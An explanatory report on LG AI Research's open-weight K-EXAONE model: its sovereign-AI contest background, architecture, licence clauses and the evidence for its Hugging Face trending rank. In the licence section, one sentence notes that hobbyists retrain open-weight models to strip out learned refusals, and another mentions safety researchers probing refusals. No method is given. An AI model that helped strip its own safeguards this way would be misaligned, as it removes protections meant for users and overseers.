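# K-EXAONE: LG's open-weight release on Hugging Face and its international reception

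## The model, its maker and the release dates

K-EXAONE is a large language model with 236 billion parameters. LG AI Research, the AI lab of the South Korean conglomerate LG, built it with state support and released it at the very end of 2025 on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, where anyone can download it. Less than two weeks later, LG announced that the model had reached second place on the platform's trending list, which ranks models by recent attention, and that Epoch AI, an American research nonprofit, had added it to a list of notable AI models. K-EXAONE also has benchmark scores and some use by developers, and these four indicators measure different things.

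### LG AI Research and the EXAONE models

LG Group dates from 1947 and does business in electronics, chemicals, telecommunications and energy. It launched LG AI Research in December 2020, according to the laboratory's English press release *LG Rolls outs 'K-EXAONE'* (2026). A year later the laboratory unveiled the first EXAONE, a 300-billion-parameter model for text and images. The name stands for "Expert AI for Everyone". Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Anyone who has the files containing them can run the model on their own machines and modify it.

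The EXAONE models that LG later offered to the public were far smaller. In August 2024, it released only a lightweight version of EXAONE 3.0, according to *생성형 AI ‘엑사원’ 4개월 만에 새 버전 공개* (LG, 2024), its Korean announcement of EXAONE 3.5. EXAONE 3.5 came in three sizes, the smallest with 2.4 billion parameters. LG offered it for research use but described the release as "open source" in the English version of the announcement (LG, 2024).

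The difference between open-weight and open-source matters for K-EXAONE, though the industry often blurs it. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence permits. An open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose. K-EXAONE is open-weight, and LG wrote its own licence for it.

Hugging Face, the American company that hosts the files, gives each model a public page, called a repository, with its weights and documentation. Open-weight models are usually published there, and LG was already using the site to distribute its EXAONE models. The larger version of EXAONE 4.0, K-EXAONE's immediate predecessor, had 32 billion parameters. In the *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), LG AI Research attributes the modest size of earlier Korean models, most of which had tens of billions of parameters, to a national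 shortage of AI data centres and chips. A government programme supplied the missing data centres and chips.

### The sovereign AI project

On 4 August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT picked five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, to build Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, counted fifteen applicants, ten of which passed a document review. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) lists the chipmaker FuriosaAI and the sister companies LG Uplus and LG CNS among LG's partners, and puts the combined support at 200 billion won.

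Computing was the most valuable part of that support. Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* gives the 2025 allocation as 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors or 1,024 of the older H100s. This seems to be the figure per team, because three teams, including LG's, were due to receive processors and SemiAnalysis puts the first-round total at about 3,000 H100 equivalents. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got none that year because they were renting processors to the project. The ministry also budgeted 10 billion won for jointly purchased data, 20 billion for broadcast video and 2.8 billion per team for custom datasets.

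When it chose the five, the ministry praised their plans to build models "from scratch" and to let other companies use the results commercially. LG's decision to publish weights was therefore partly a response to the terms of the competition. 서 (2026) reported in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* that all four teams in the second round, including LG's, put their weights on Hugging Face.

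The project is an elimination contest that was originally meant to drop one team every six months, but the first evaluation, on 15 January 2026, removed both Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessment and 25 to user feedback, according to Asia Business Daily (2026). LG came first overall. Naver Cloud failed the project's "sovereignty" requirement because of a dispute over the weights of its encoder, the component that prepares input for the rest of the model. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026) includes the ministry's explanation.

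Motif Technologies, a startup, then filled a vacant place in the contest but was eliminated on 18 August. That left LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, which are to receive about 1,000 B200 GPUs for the next stage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). In January, AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026) reported that the two final models would be chosen within the year, but by August the date had moved to early 2027, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (2026). LG has meanwhile released K-EXAONE 2.0 and K-EXAONE 2.5, and it aims to finish its third-stage model by January 2027 (황, 2026, *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*).

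LG therefore had reasons beyond the usual commercial ones to advertise a good reception abroad. The ministry itself cites foreign recognition as a sign of the project's success. Lee reports that in August the ministry pointed out that Epoch AI had listed models from all four remaining teams.

### Why LG calls a downloadable model "proprietary"

LG ends the abstract of its technical report by calling K-EXAONE "a powerful proprietary AI foundation model". The address where anyone can download the model appears just below. This looks like a contradiction to most English-speaking readers in the field, since "proprietary" ordinarily describes a model whose weights the developer does not release. The testing company Artificial Analysis makes the same distinction and classes the model as open weights on its page *K-EXAONE*.

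Translation is the likely cause. The programme's Korean name is 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트, as used by 박 (2026) in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*. The first word, *dokja*, means done on one's own, without relying on others. "Independent" translates it well. "Proprietary" is also possible, in the sense of "our own", but it suggests closed access, which the Korean word does not.

English-language outlets use "proprietary" and "independent" inconsistently. Asia Business Daily's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally* has "Proprietary" in its headline but "independent AI foundation model project" in its text. DigitalToday called the project "proprietary" in one January article and "independent" in another.

 

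LG has also varied the programme's name. LG AI Research's web article *Korea's Flagship AI, Completed with Proprietary Technology* calls it the "Proprietary AI Foundation Model Project", but by July 2026 LG AI Research was writing "Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project". In these texts, "proprietary" means that LG designed and trained the model itself instead of adapting a foreign one. The word is also accurate in the legal sense, because LG keeps ownership of K-EXAONE and sets the terms of use.

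### Architecture, size and training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In a dense model such as EXAONE 4.0, every token passes through all the parameters. K-EXAONE has a mixture-of-experts design, so each token skips most of the parameters. Each of its 48 layers except the first contains 128 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The eight highest-scoring experts, which may differ from one token to the next, process the token along with one shared expert that processes every token, and the layer combines their outputs.

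As a result, only about 23 billion of the 236 billion parameters, or nearly 10 per cent, are active for any one token. This is more than the 7 per cent of experts used (nine out of 129) because every token also passes through shared parts of the network, such as the attention layers. The design saves computation but not memory, because the router may select any expert for any token and all the weights must therefore be kept in memory. At one byte per parameter, they take up about 236 gigabytes.

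A model uses attention to relate each token to earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. To reduce the computation needed for long inputs, 36 of K-EXAONE's layers limit attention to a window of 128 tokens, while the other 12 cover the whole text. The maximum length is 256K tokens, or exactly 262,144 according to *EXAONE MoE*, a page of documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers software. LG equates this to more than 400 A4 pages.

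LG also enlarged the vocabulary from 100,000 to 150,000 tokens, some of which cover whole phrases such as "New York". As a result, each token carries about 30 per cent more text on average. An added module drafts one token ahead and makes generation about 1.5 times as fast. The press release described this as a boost "by 150%", which would literally mean two and a half times as fast.

K-EXAONE handles text only, in Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese and Vietnamese, and can answer either directly or after a stretch of written reasoning. LG trained it on 11 trillion tokens and puts the computation at 1.52 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

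6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (11 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.52 × 10²⁴

The match is so close that LG probably calculated its figure this way instead of measuring it on the hardware. On 1,024 H100s, at a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, the run would take about six weeks. That fits within the five months LG's consortium took to complete the model, according to DigitalToday (2026). Jinsik Lee, head of the laboratory's EXAONE team, said that time and infrastructure were tight and that K-EXAONE used only about half of the available data.

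After this pre-training came supervised examples, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and tuning towards human preferences. On the reinforcement learning, LG's two accounts disagree. For each problem the model generates a group of G answers, and training compares the reward r of each answer with the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(G−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ

If every answer earns the same reward, all these differences are zero. LG says in the technical report that it dropped such problems. In its website article, however, it says the same algorithm, AGAPO, keeps the problems that the model got entirely wrong and attaches a small penalty to the answers, so that the model learns from its failures. These two accounts cannot both be true of the same training run.

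### What LG published and what it kept back

The training code might settle that question, but nothing in the technical report indicates that LG released it. LG does publish many training details, including the optimizer, the peak learning rate of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴, the weights of the auxiliary objectives, and the formulas for reinforcement and preference learning. It also links to a GitHub repository but doesn't describe any training code there. An engineer could use these details to imitate the method but not to reproduce the training run.

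The larger gap in LG's disclosure is the training data. LG describes its corpus only by type, as filtered web text, synthetic documents with reasoning added, and material from the Korea Data Industry Promotion Agency, a public body under the science ministry. It doesn't list the sources or give their proportions. LG AI Research lists five datasets on Hugging Face, including one of a million entries and one of 600, both tiny compared with the 11 trillion tokens in the training corpus.

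LG published the weights, the report and the licence, whose full text is in the report's appendix. Outsiders can run the model, test it and train it further. They cannot search the training data for copyrighted text or for benchmark questions that would inflate the scores, so on both points they depend on LG's assurances about its internal reviews.

### When the release took place

Published release dates for the model differ by up to 12 days. Artificial Analysis gives 31 December 2025. *K-EXAONE-236B-A23B*, a page in the LLM Stats catalogue, gives the same date but is weak evidence for it. The page also lists the release date as "Unknown", and it wrongly describes "A23B", LG's label for 23 billion active parameters, as a method of compressing the weights.

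Events before and after 31 December are better evidence for that release date. The ministry had said it would judge models that the teams completed by the end of 2025. The five teams appeared at a public event in Seoul on 30 December, and Asia Business Daily reported that day on LG's presentation of the model and the company's own results on 13 benchmarks. The technical report, posted to the preprint server arXiv on 5 January 2026, already contained the address of the Hugging Face repository. A revised version followed on 9 January. These events are consistent with a release on 31 December, but not with a first release on 11 or 12 January.

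LG publicized K-EXAONE after releasing it. On 11 January it announced the model's benchmark results and rankings to the Korean press. The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* reports that the weights were already on Hugging Face and that the model had climbed the trending list after their release. LG opened its English press release of 12 January by saying it had "today announced the public release" of K-EXAONE, but further down it reported how the model had ranked on Hugging Face immediately after its release. Readers who rely on the opening sentence will date the model to January. The ministry announced the results of its first evaluation on 15 January.

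## What the licence allows and forbids

Anyone who downloads K-EXAONE enters into a contract with LG. Companies may use the model in their own business, but they need LG's consent to supply it to others commercially. Because of that limit, the K-EXAONE AI Model License Agreement is not an open-source licence. Its wording also leaves it unclear whether companies may use the model in an app for paying customers, which is a very common use of language models.

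LG printed the licence agreement in full in the first version of the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*, dated 5 January 2026. The licensor is LG Management Development Institute, an LG company, and users accept the terms by downloading, installing, copying or using the model. A company that plans to rely on the printed text should compare it with the licence file in the Hugging Face repository, which is the copy that comes with the weights.

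### The grant and its commercial limit

Clause 2.1 gives the user a worldwide licence to download, use, modify and distribute the model and to create derivative works from it, "for commercial and non-commercial purposes". The licence is non-exclusive, non-transferable and "irrevocable", and the agreement mentions no fee. Anyone who distributes the model must include the agreement and use a name that begins with "K-EXAONE".

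The agreement defines a derivative work broadly, as any modification of the model, including changes to its architecture or parameters. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, plainly counts. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, most likely counts too. The chipmaker FuriosaAI offers a 4-bit version for its own processors, according to its developer documentation. The version's name, K-EXAONE-236B-A23B-NVFP4A16, follows the licence's naming rule.

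Clause 2.2 limits this grant by requiring a separate agreement with LG to distribute the model or a derivative work, sublicense it or make it available to third parties "for commercial purposes". That phrase more plausibly applies to the whole list, although grammatically it could apply only to "make it available". In that case all distribution would need LG's consent, which would cancel the right to distribute non-commercially in clause 2.1.

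The agreement doesn't define "commercial purposes" or specify whose purposes count. A company that gives away a modified model to attract customers has a commercial aim, even though it earns nothing from the download.

### Restrictions on use

Clause 3.2 forbids illegal, fraudulent or "unauthorized" use. Clause 3.3, headed "Ethical Use", forbids users to generate or spread false, misleading or harmful information, or to create content that is discriminatory or "otherwise offensive" towards people because of their race, religion, nationality or similar characteristics. Users also may not infringe other people's rights or use the model in a way that causes "physical, mental, emotional, or financial harm" to any individual, organization or community, and they must take all reasonable measures to prevent misuse.

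Read literally, these rules cover a lot of ordinary work. A safety researcher who asks the model for fake news, to see whether it refuses, is trying to generate false information. A company whose product takes customers from a rival causes that rival financial harm. LG presumably has neither case in mind, but the clause has no exception for research, fiction or fair competition and does not require intent to harm. LG may end the licence over a breach of any term, including these rules.

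### Outputs, liability and disputes

LG claims no ownership of the model's output and makes the user solely responsible for it (clause 4.2). The agreement also transfers no patent rights or trademarks. If LG held a patent on a method used in the model, the user would have to argue that permission to use the model implies permission to use that method.

LG provides the model "as is", with no warranty that it is accurate or that it doesn't infringe anyone's rights, and excludes liability for indirect losses such as lost profits. Clause 6.2 requires the user to cover losses and reasonable legal fees that LG or its affiliates incur through claims connected with the user's use of the model, even if the user has broken no rule. If a publisher sued LG because a user's chatbot reproduced an article from the training data, the clause as worded would require the user to pay LG's legal costs, although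 LG chose the training data and has not published a list of it. An arbitrator might well read the clause more narrowly.

Korean law governs the agreement. Disputes go to a single arbitrator in Seoul under the international rules of the Korean Commercial Arbitration Board, and the proceedings are in Korean. LG's earlier EXAONE licences also provided for arbitration in Seoul through the same board, but in English. The change is odd for a model that LG was promoting abroad, because a foreign company now needs Korean-speaking counsel and translations even for a small dispute.

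### Five cases

The licence allows a bank to run K-EXAONE on its own servers to summarize loan files. Clause 2.1 covers commercial use, and the agreement treats an organization and the people it authorizes as one user, so the bank's employees are not third parties. The bank's licence may not cover an insurer in the same financial group, because the insurer is a separate legal entity, the licence is non-transferable, and the agreement gives no rights to a user's affiliates. The simplest precaution is for the insurer to download its own copy of the model and accept the agreement in its own name.

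It is unclear how the licence treats a start-up that sells an app built on K-EXAONE. Clause 2.1 allows commercial use, and the start-up is arguably doing only that, because its customers never receive the weights. They type questions and read answers, which LG does not claim to own. But clause 2.2 covers "making available" as well as distributing, and a customer who can put questions to the model does have it available in some sense.

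The oldest EXAONE licence, LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.0*, extends its ban on distribution to "making the Model available as part of a service, product, or solution", whether free or paid. The start-up's lawyer could point out that LG left those words out of the K-EXAONE licence. LG's lawyer could reply that "making available" kept its earlier meaning. The second argument seems somewhat stronger, so the start-up would be wise to get LG's written agreement before launch. A product in which the model runs in the background, such as one that sorts a client's invoices overnight, is easier to defend as ordinary commercial use.

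A cloud company that charges for access to K-EXAONE needs a separate agreement however the licence is read. LLM Stats lists one company that provides such access, FriendliAI. But if a company only rents out processors, and its customer downloads and runs the weights, the customer is the user and the company has supplied only hardware.

A researcher may post a fine-tuned version free of charge if the agreement is included and the name starts with "K-EXAONE". Anyone who downloads that version must follow the same restrictions, including the one on commercial supply. It is less clear whether a business may post a free version. FuriosaAI's 4-bit version helps make its processors attractive, which looks like a commercial purpose, but FuriosaAI belongs to LG's consortium and may have a separate arrangement. A chipmaker without one would have to argue that a free download is not commercial distribution.

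The licence does not expressly ban training another model on K-EXAONE's outputs, a technique called distillation. All three of LG's earlier EXAONE licences did, so the omission is probably deliberate. The licence defines output to include numerical data as well as text, so the term seems to cover the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which engineers often use in distillation.

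The firm runs some risk that LG would call the new model a derivative work of K-EXAONE. The firm would then need LG's consent to sell it and would have to name it after K-EXAONE. The better reading is that the new model is not a derivative work, because the firm has not changed K-EXAONE itself, but the definition is partly circular, since it includes any "derivative work of the Model". A firm that collects Korean question-and-answer pairs faces little risk. A firm that tries to copy the model's behaviour as closely as possible faces more risk, both for this reason and because the licence bans reverse engineering.

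### Two contradictions in the text

Clause 2.1 describes the licence as irrevocable, but clause 7.1 lets LG terminate it with immediate effect. Under clause 7.1, LG may terminate "at any time, with or without cause", but the sentence ends with the condition "if User breaches any term". If that condition applies to the whole sentence, LG can terminate only after a breach, so "with or without cause" has no effect. Otherwise, LG can end anyone's licence at will, and calling it irrevocable is meaningless.

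The history of the wording favours the first reading, under which LG cannot withdraw the licence from a user who complies. LG's three earlier licences described the grant as "revocable" and had almost the same termination clause. For K-EXAONE, LG changed that word but seems to have carried the termination clause over. The deliberate change should count for more than the carried-over clause.

The licence is less secure than it sounds, because a user could easily breach the clause on ethical use and the agreement gives no period in which to correct a breach. After termination, the user must stop using the model, destroy every copy, including backups and modified versions, and send LG written proof. A company that had built a product on its own fine-tuned K-EXAONE would lose that version along with the original.

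The other contradiction concerns reverse engineering. Clause 3.1 forbids users to try to derive the model's "source code, underlying ideas, algorithms, or structure", except where the law expressly permits it. But LG describes the structure in the technical report, down to the number of layers, experts and attention heads. Clause 2.1 also lets users modify the model, which the agreement defines to include changing its architecture, and they can't do that without first examining the structure.

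LG used nearly identical wording in the earlier EXAONE licences, and it reads like a standard term from software contracts. Such a term suits a vendor that sells a compiled program and keeps the source code secret, but it fits published weights badly. An arbitrator would probably let the specific permission to modify the model prevail over the general ban, and apply the ban to things LG kept back, such as its training code.

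That is an interpretation, and a cautious university lawyer could reach another, because interpretability researchers try to work out which algorithms a network has learned, which is close to what the wording of clause 3.1 prohibits.

The same clause forbids users from circumventing "technical protection measures". Hobbyists often retrain open-weight models so that they stop refusing requests. The agreement leaves open whether refusals learned in training count as a technical protection measure.

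### The earlier EXAONE licences

K-EXAONE's terms were much looser than those of earlier EXAONE models. In *국내 최초 오픈소스 AI ‘엑사원(EXAONE) 3.0’ 공개* (2024), LG announced EXAONE 3.0 as South Korea's first open-source AI, but offered it for research only. Maginative's *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0* described the licence as restrictive and said it severely constrained use of the model.

LG released EXAONE 3.0 on 7 August 2024 and announced a new licence the next day "for revitalizing the research ecosystem", according to LG AI Research's *EXAONE 3.0* (2024). This was probably the change from version 1.0 to version 1.1, because a copy of the model on Hugging Face carries LG Management Development Institute's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1*.

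Version 1.0 allowed only internal research. Users could modify the model but could not share it or their modified versions, and when they published results they could include only as much output as they needed to present them. Other researchers had to repeat the training to check or build on a fine-tuned model. Version 1.1, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1* reproduces in full, let users distribute the model and its derivatives for research. It also introduced a rule that the name of a modified model must begin with "EXAONE".

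Under both versions, LG owned the outputs, and version 1.1 required users to destroy them when the licence ended. Neither version allowed anyone to use the outputs to develop another model, so researchers could not use EXAONE as a cheap source of Korean training data.

LG gave up its claim to the model's outputs in version 1.2 of the licence, which covered EXAONE 4.0. According to the text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, LG also added education to the permitted purposes and narrowed the ban on training other models to models that compete with its own. The model card advertised "more flexible licensing terms", according to a third-party copy on Hugging Face, *EXAONE 4.0 32B*. LG still forbade users to exploit the outputs commercially, and it could change the agreement at any time by posting a new text.

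| Licence | Permitted purposes | Sharing the weights | Outputs | Training other models on outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 1.0-NC | Internal research | Forbidden | LG owns them | Forbidden |
| EXAONE 1.1-NC | Research | For research only | LG owns them | Forbidden |
| EXAONE 1.2-NC | Research and education | For research and education only | LG claims no rights | Forbidden for models that compete with LG's |
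| K-EXAONE | Commercial and non-commercial | Free for non-commercial purposes; commercially only with LG's agreement | LG claims no ownership | No express ban |
| Apache 2.0 | Any | Free, including commercially | No claim | No ban |

LG therefore loosened its terms most with the K-EXAONE licence. It allowed commercial use and gave up the right to change the terms unilaterally. It also removed a sentence claiming other people's modified versions as its "exclusive property". Under the earlier licences, a laboratory that fine-tuned EXAONE did not own the result.

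LG did not extend the new terms to its other models. EXAONE 4.5, a model for images and text, still came under version 1.2-NC when LG released it in April 2026, more than three months after K-EXAONE. LG AI Research reported in July that two South Korean ministries had chosen EXAONE 4.5 for public services. One will use it to analyse more than 39,000 safety reports a day.

This suggests that LG loosened its terms because of the sovereign AI project, whose organizers wanted other companies to be able to use the results, not because it had changed its mind about licensing in general. EXAONE 4.5 has a non-commercial licence, so any business that wants to use it needs LG's permission.

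### Whether K-EXAONE is open source

K-EXAONE's licence does not meet the Open Source Definition, the ten criteria by which the Open Source Initiative (OSI), an American nonprofit, judges software licences. The first criterion requires that people be free to sell the software as part of a larger collection, but clause 2.2 requires LG's consent for this. The sixth forbids restrictions on fields of use, but clause 3.3 restricts how the model may be used. LG's requirement that modified versions carry the same name also fits poorly with the Definition, which lets an author require a different name so that nobody mistakes a modified version for the original.

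The OSI has a separate definition for AI, under which an open-source system is one that people are free to use, study, modify and share, according to 권's 2026 report for South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, *글로벌 AI 경쟁력 확보를 위한 오픈소스AI 활성화 방안*. K-EXAONE's licence lets people modify the model almost without conditions. It limits use through its ethical rules and requires consent for commercial sharing. People can study the model freely in practice, but the clause on reverse engineering casts doubt on that freedom.

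The definition also distinguishes open-source systems and models from open weights alone. The Linux Foundation, an industry body for open-source software, makes finer distinctions in its Model Openness Framework, which divides a model into 17 components. It sorts releases into three levels, from "open model" at the lowest to "open science" at the highest, according to which components the developer has published. K-EXAONE could not reach the highest level without its training data.

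When 권 asked 371 South Korean AI developers what open-source AI should disclose above all, they chose the model, information about the data, the training data and the technical documentation. Only the model and the technical documentation are largely available for K-EXAONE. Even so, people still use the term "open source" loosely. 권 carefully sets out the formal definitions, but then lists LG AI Research among five companies that lead open-source AI in South Korea, with EXAONE 3.0, a research-only model, as its main example.

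Catalogues that reduce a licence to a word or two give K-EXAONE conflicting labels. Artificial Analysis lists a "K Exaone" licence that "allows commercial use", which is correct for the bank but could mislead the cloud company if it reads no further. LLM Stats lists the licence as "Proprietary", a word as ambiguous here as in LG's own texts. ScanCode LicenseDB, a reference database of licence texts, lists EXAONE licence version 1.1-NC under "Proprietary Free" and the similar version 1.2-NC under "Non-Commercial", although both forbid commercial use.

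The European Open Source AI Index's *EXAONE* (2026) gives a more detailed, item-by-item assessment of EXAONE 4.0.1, a close relative of K-EXAONE's predecessor. It found the final weights, a preprint and a description of the hardware. It found no data from either stage of training, no weights for the base model (the version before fine-tuning) and no peer-reviewed paper. LG had set up a code repository, but it contained no training code. The index also recorded that the OSI had not approved the licence.

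That rating doesn't carry over to K-EXAONE automatically, and the newer licence is more generous, but LG disclosed and withheld much the same things.

### Apache 2.0 and the other Korean teams

LG dropped its own licence for the next model, K-EXAONE 2.0, which it released under the Apache 2.0 licence on 31 July 2026. LG AI Research's announcement said the aim was to "promote openness and adoption". Its model card, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, adds that the wider AI ecosystem should be able to "inspect, deploy, and build upon" the model. The old licence hindered each of these uses or left it uncertain.

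Apache 2.0 lets both the start-up and the cloud company sell what they like without asking LG. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. The licence has no rules on ethical use and no arbitration clause, and it does not require ordinary users to cover LG's legal costs.

Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence, which ends for anyone who sues over patents in the work. LG required people to call their versions "K-EXAONE", whereas Apache 2.0 gives them no right to use the licensor's trademarks except to describe where the work came from.

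The Korea Times' *LG unveils 750 bil.-parameter frontier AI model K-EXAONE 2.0* (2026) described the new terms as "allowing unrestricted commercial use". This is accurate, apart from the small requirements on redistribution.

LG was catching up with SK Telecom, which had used Apache 2.0 since its first model in the project, A.X K1, as 서 reported in a comparison of the four teams then in the contest. Upstage based its own Solar licence on Apache 2.0. It allows commercial use, modification and redistribution, but the name of any derivative model must begin with "Solar", and the related screens and documents must display "Built with Solar". Motif's licence, the strictest of the four, allowed use, modification and redistribution for personal, educational and non-commercial research purposes, and required prior written permission for commercial purposes.

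K-EXAONE's licence was more restrictive than Upstage's but less restrictive than Motif's. It had a naming rule like Upstage's, but unlike Upstage, LG did not let companies redistribute its model commercially. A bank could use K-EXAONE without contacting LG, but had to write to Motif before using Motif's model.

The competition probably played a part in the change, though LG did not mention it as a reason. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were all trying to show the government that other companies would build on their models, and a company choosing between two Korean models of similar quality had one reason fewer to pick LG's. An industry source told 서 that how quickly a model spreads through industry matters as much as its technical scale. LG also faced foreign competition. 권 points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, another standard open-source licence.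 Meta's Llama licence, by contrast, restricts companies whose services have more than 700 million monthly users. 권 concludes that Korean companies release models mainly to prove their technical ability, since they are not yet well known. Restrictive terms work against that aim by discouraging outsiders from trying the model in products.

The change did not apply to the original K-EXAONE. Artificial Analysis still lists that model under the "K Exaone" licence, on a page that recommends K-EXAONE 2.0 as the newer release. Companies with modest hardware cannot easily switch to the new model for its freer terms, because it has 750 billion parameters and LG's instructions for running it specify two servers with eight Nvidia H200 processors each.

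LG made K-EXAONE 2.0 by "upcycling" K-EXAONE, which means enlarging the trained network in depth and width and then continuing to train it. As the owner, LG could release the result under any licence. Anyone else who upcycled K-EXAONE would have made a derivative work and would need LG's agreement to sell it.

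## Second place on Hugging Face's trending list and the first reactions

K-EXAONE probably reached second place on Hugging Face's trending list, but the claim comes only from LG. LG took the rank as a sign of "strong international interest", which is more than the list measures, since a model's position seems to depend mainly on how many users liked it in the past week.

### How the trending list works

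*State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the platform grew to 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. The trending list helps visitors find the few models that are attracting attention now.

Sylvain Lesage, a Hugging Face employee, set up a dataset that records the top 20 trending models every day, along with the top 20 datasets and the top 20 Spaces, which are apps that run on the site. The description that Hugging Face publishes with it includes the clearest staff explanation of the trending list, a single sentence saying that trending repositories "reflect the likes given by Hugging Face users in the last week".

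That description is older than K-EXAONE, and Lesage wrote it for users of the dataset, not to specify how the ranking works. Hugging Face does not seem to have published the formula. In the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, a user asked whether downloads, updates or likes count, and the only person who replied guessed that the criteria are "probably not publicized". Another user asked for a definition in *Search "Trending" models in HfApi* and received only a web address for fetching the list with a program.

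Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* includes a "trendingScore" separate from a repository's likes, so the site apparently calculates a score instead of sorting by a visible count. Spaces, the site's apps, also have this score, but Lesage's dataset has no download figures for them, so their score probably doesn't depend on downloads. If Hugging Face uses the same formula for models, which is likely but unconfirmed, downloads don't affect a model's rank either. Outsiders still can't tell whether a like from today counts for more than one from six days ago, or whether the site discounts likes from suspicious accounts.

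A ranking by recent likes can differ greatly from a ranking by total likes. If an old model has 10,000 likes, 50 of them from this week, and a new model has 300, all from this week, the new model ranks higher on the trending list. All of a model's likes count in its first week, but after that it drops unless it keeps getting new ones.

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts downloads by requests for certain files, so that a model split into many files is not counted many times. The usual figure covers only the last 30 days and can therefore fall, which puzzled a researcher tracking OpenAI's Whisper speech model in *Model download statistics*. Automated systems also download models repeatedly, whereas a like normally takes a person with an account, though that person need not have used the model.

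### Where the second-place claim comes from

LG claimed in both of its January announcements that K-EXAONE reached second place on Hugging Face's trending list. In the English one, LG AI Research says the model "rose to #2 in global model trend rankings" immediately after its release. LG doesn't give the date, the number of likes, the model in first place or how long K-EXAONE held its position.

The news reports don't fill these gaps. Asia Business Daily, Digital Today and The Korea Times repeat the claim almost word for word, so they amount to one source. Digital Today and The Korea Times include charts from LG, but these compare benchmark results and don't show the trending list.

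LG released K-EXAONE's weights on 31 December and announced its second-place rank on 11 January, so the model must have reached that rank at some point in those 12 days, probably early on. PromptLayer, a company that sells tools for managing prompts, says LG created the repository on 26 December. That doesn't necessarily mean the release was earlier, because an owner can keep a repository private until launch.

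It is also unclear which list LG meant. Hugging Face visitors can sort all models by trending or first filter them by type, such as text generation. "Global" suggests the full list, which ranks language models alongside image and speech models. Second place there would be harder to reach than among text models only.

There is still good reason to believe LG. The list was public, and LG's rivals in the sovereign AI project could have checked it that week and had an incentive to expose a false claim. But the claim lacks an independent record. Lesage's dataset would contain one if its daily script was still running in January 2026. It would show K-EXAONE's rank and likes that week, and which model was in first place. However, the script records the list only once a day, so it could have missed a rank that lasted a few hours.

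A few hundred enthusiasts can put a model near the top of Hugging Face's trending list. PromptLayer's page, which dates from some time after the launch, lists 563 likes for K-EXAONE since its release. Unless many users later withdrew their likes, at most 563 people, or about one Hugging Face user in 23,000, put it in second place. Most users never look at most models, so the small number is no embarrassment for LG.

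### Other Korean models on the list

On 8 January Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote on LinkedIn that three South Korean models were among the popular models on the site, according to Seok, a reporter for Digital Today. Seok names only one of them, SK Telecom's A.X K1, but K-EXAONE was very likely another, given the rank LG reported.

Delangue's post comes closest to outside support for LG's claim, since he has no stake in the Korean contest and noticed Korean models on the site in the same period. He does have an interest in promoting open models, which his company hosts, and he was arguing that countries other than the United States and China can develop AI too. In the part Seok quotes, he doesn't assess the quality of any of the models. Seok took Nvidia's repost as public backing for the Korean companies, but a repost is weak evidence of that, especially from the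 company that makes the project's processors.

Hugging Face gives a different date. Its March 2026 review says that three South Korean models trended at the same time in February 2026, and the caption to its picture of the list gives the same date. The text doesn't name the models. Either Korean models trended together twice, or the review has the wrong month. An error is possible, because the review's next sentence contains an editing mistake and opens with two dates, "In March 2026, In 2026".

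By February, K-EXAONE was at least a month old, and all the likes from its launch had dropped out of the weekly count. If it was one of the three then, it was still attracting new attention well after LG's publicity. But if the picture shows the list in early January, it adds nothing to what Delangue wrote at the time.

Three Korean models were on the list at once, which also suggests that some of the attention went to the government's programme rather than to K-EXAONE in particular. A developer who read about the contest might well have looked up and liked several of the models.

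On 11 January, the same day LG publicized its rank, SK Telecom announced that its own model, A.X K1, had passed 8,800 downloads in the four days after the company published its technical report. Digital Today printed a screenshot of the site's download counter from that day, which showed 8,764. The difference is trivial, and readers could check SK Telecom's figure against the screenshot, whereas LG's rank came with nothing to check it against.

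Both companies had a reason to look popular that week, because the ministry was about to announce the results of its first evaluation.

Lee Seunghyun, a vice president at the South Korean AI company 42Maru, wrote on Facebook that SK Telecom's A.X K1 "showed value beyond from-scratch". He rated the model on his own scale for sovereign AI and concluded that it met the standard for technological sovereignty. Other people on LinkedIn and Facebook praised its Apache 2.0 licence, an advantage that K-EXAONE did not have.

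### What a high rank can and cannot show

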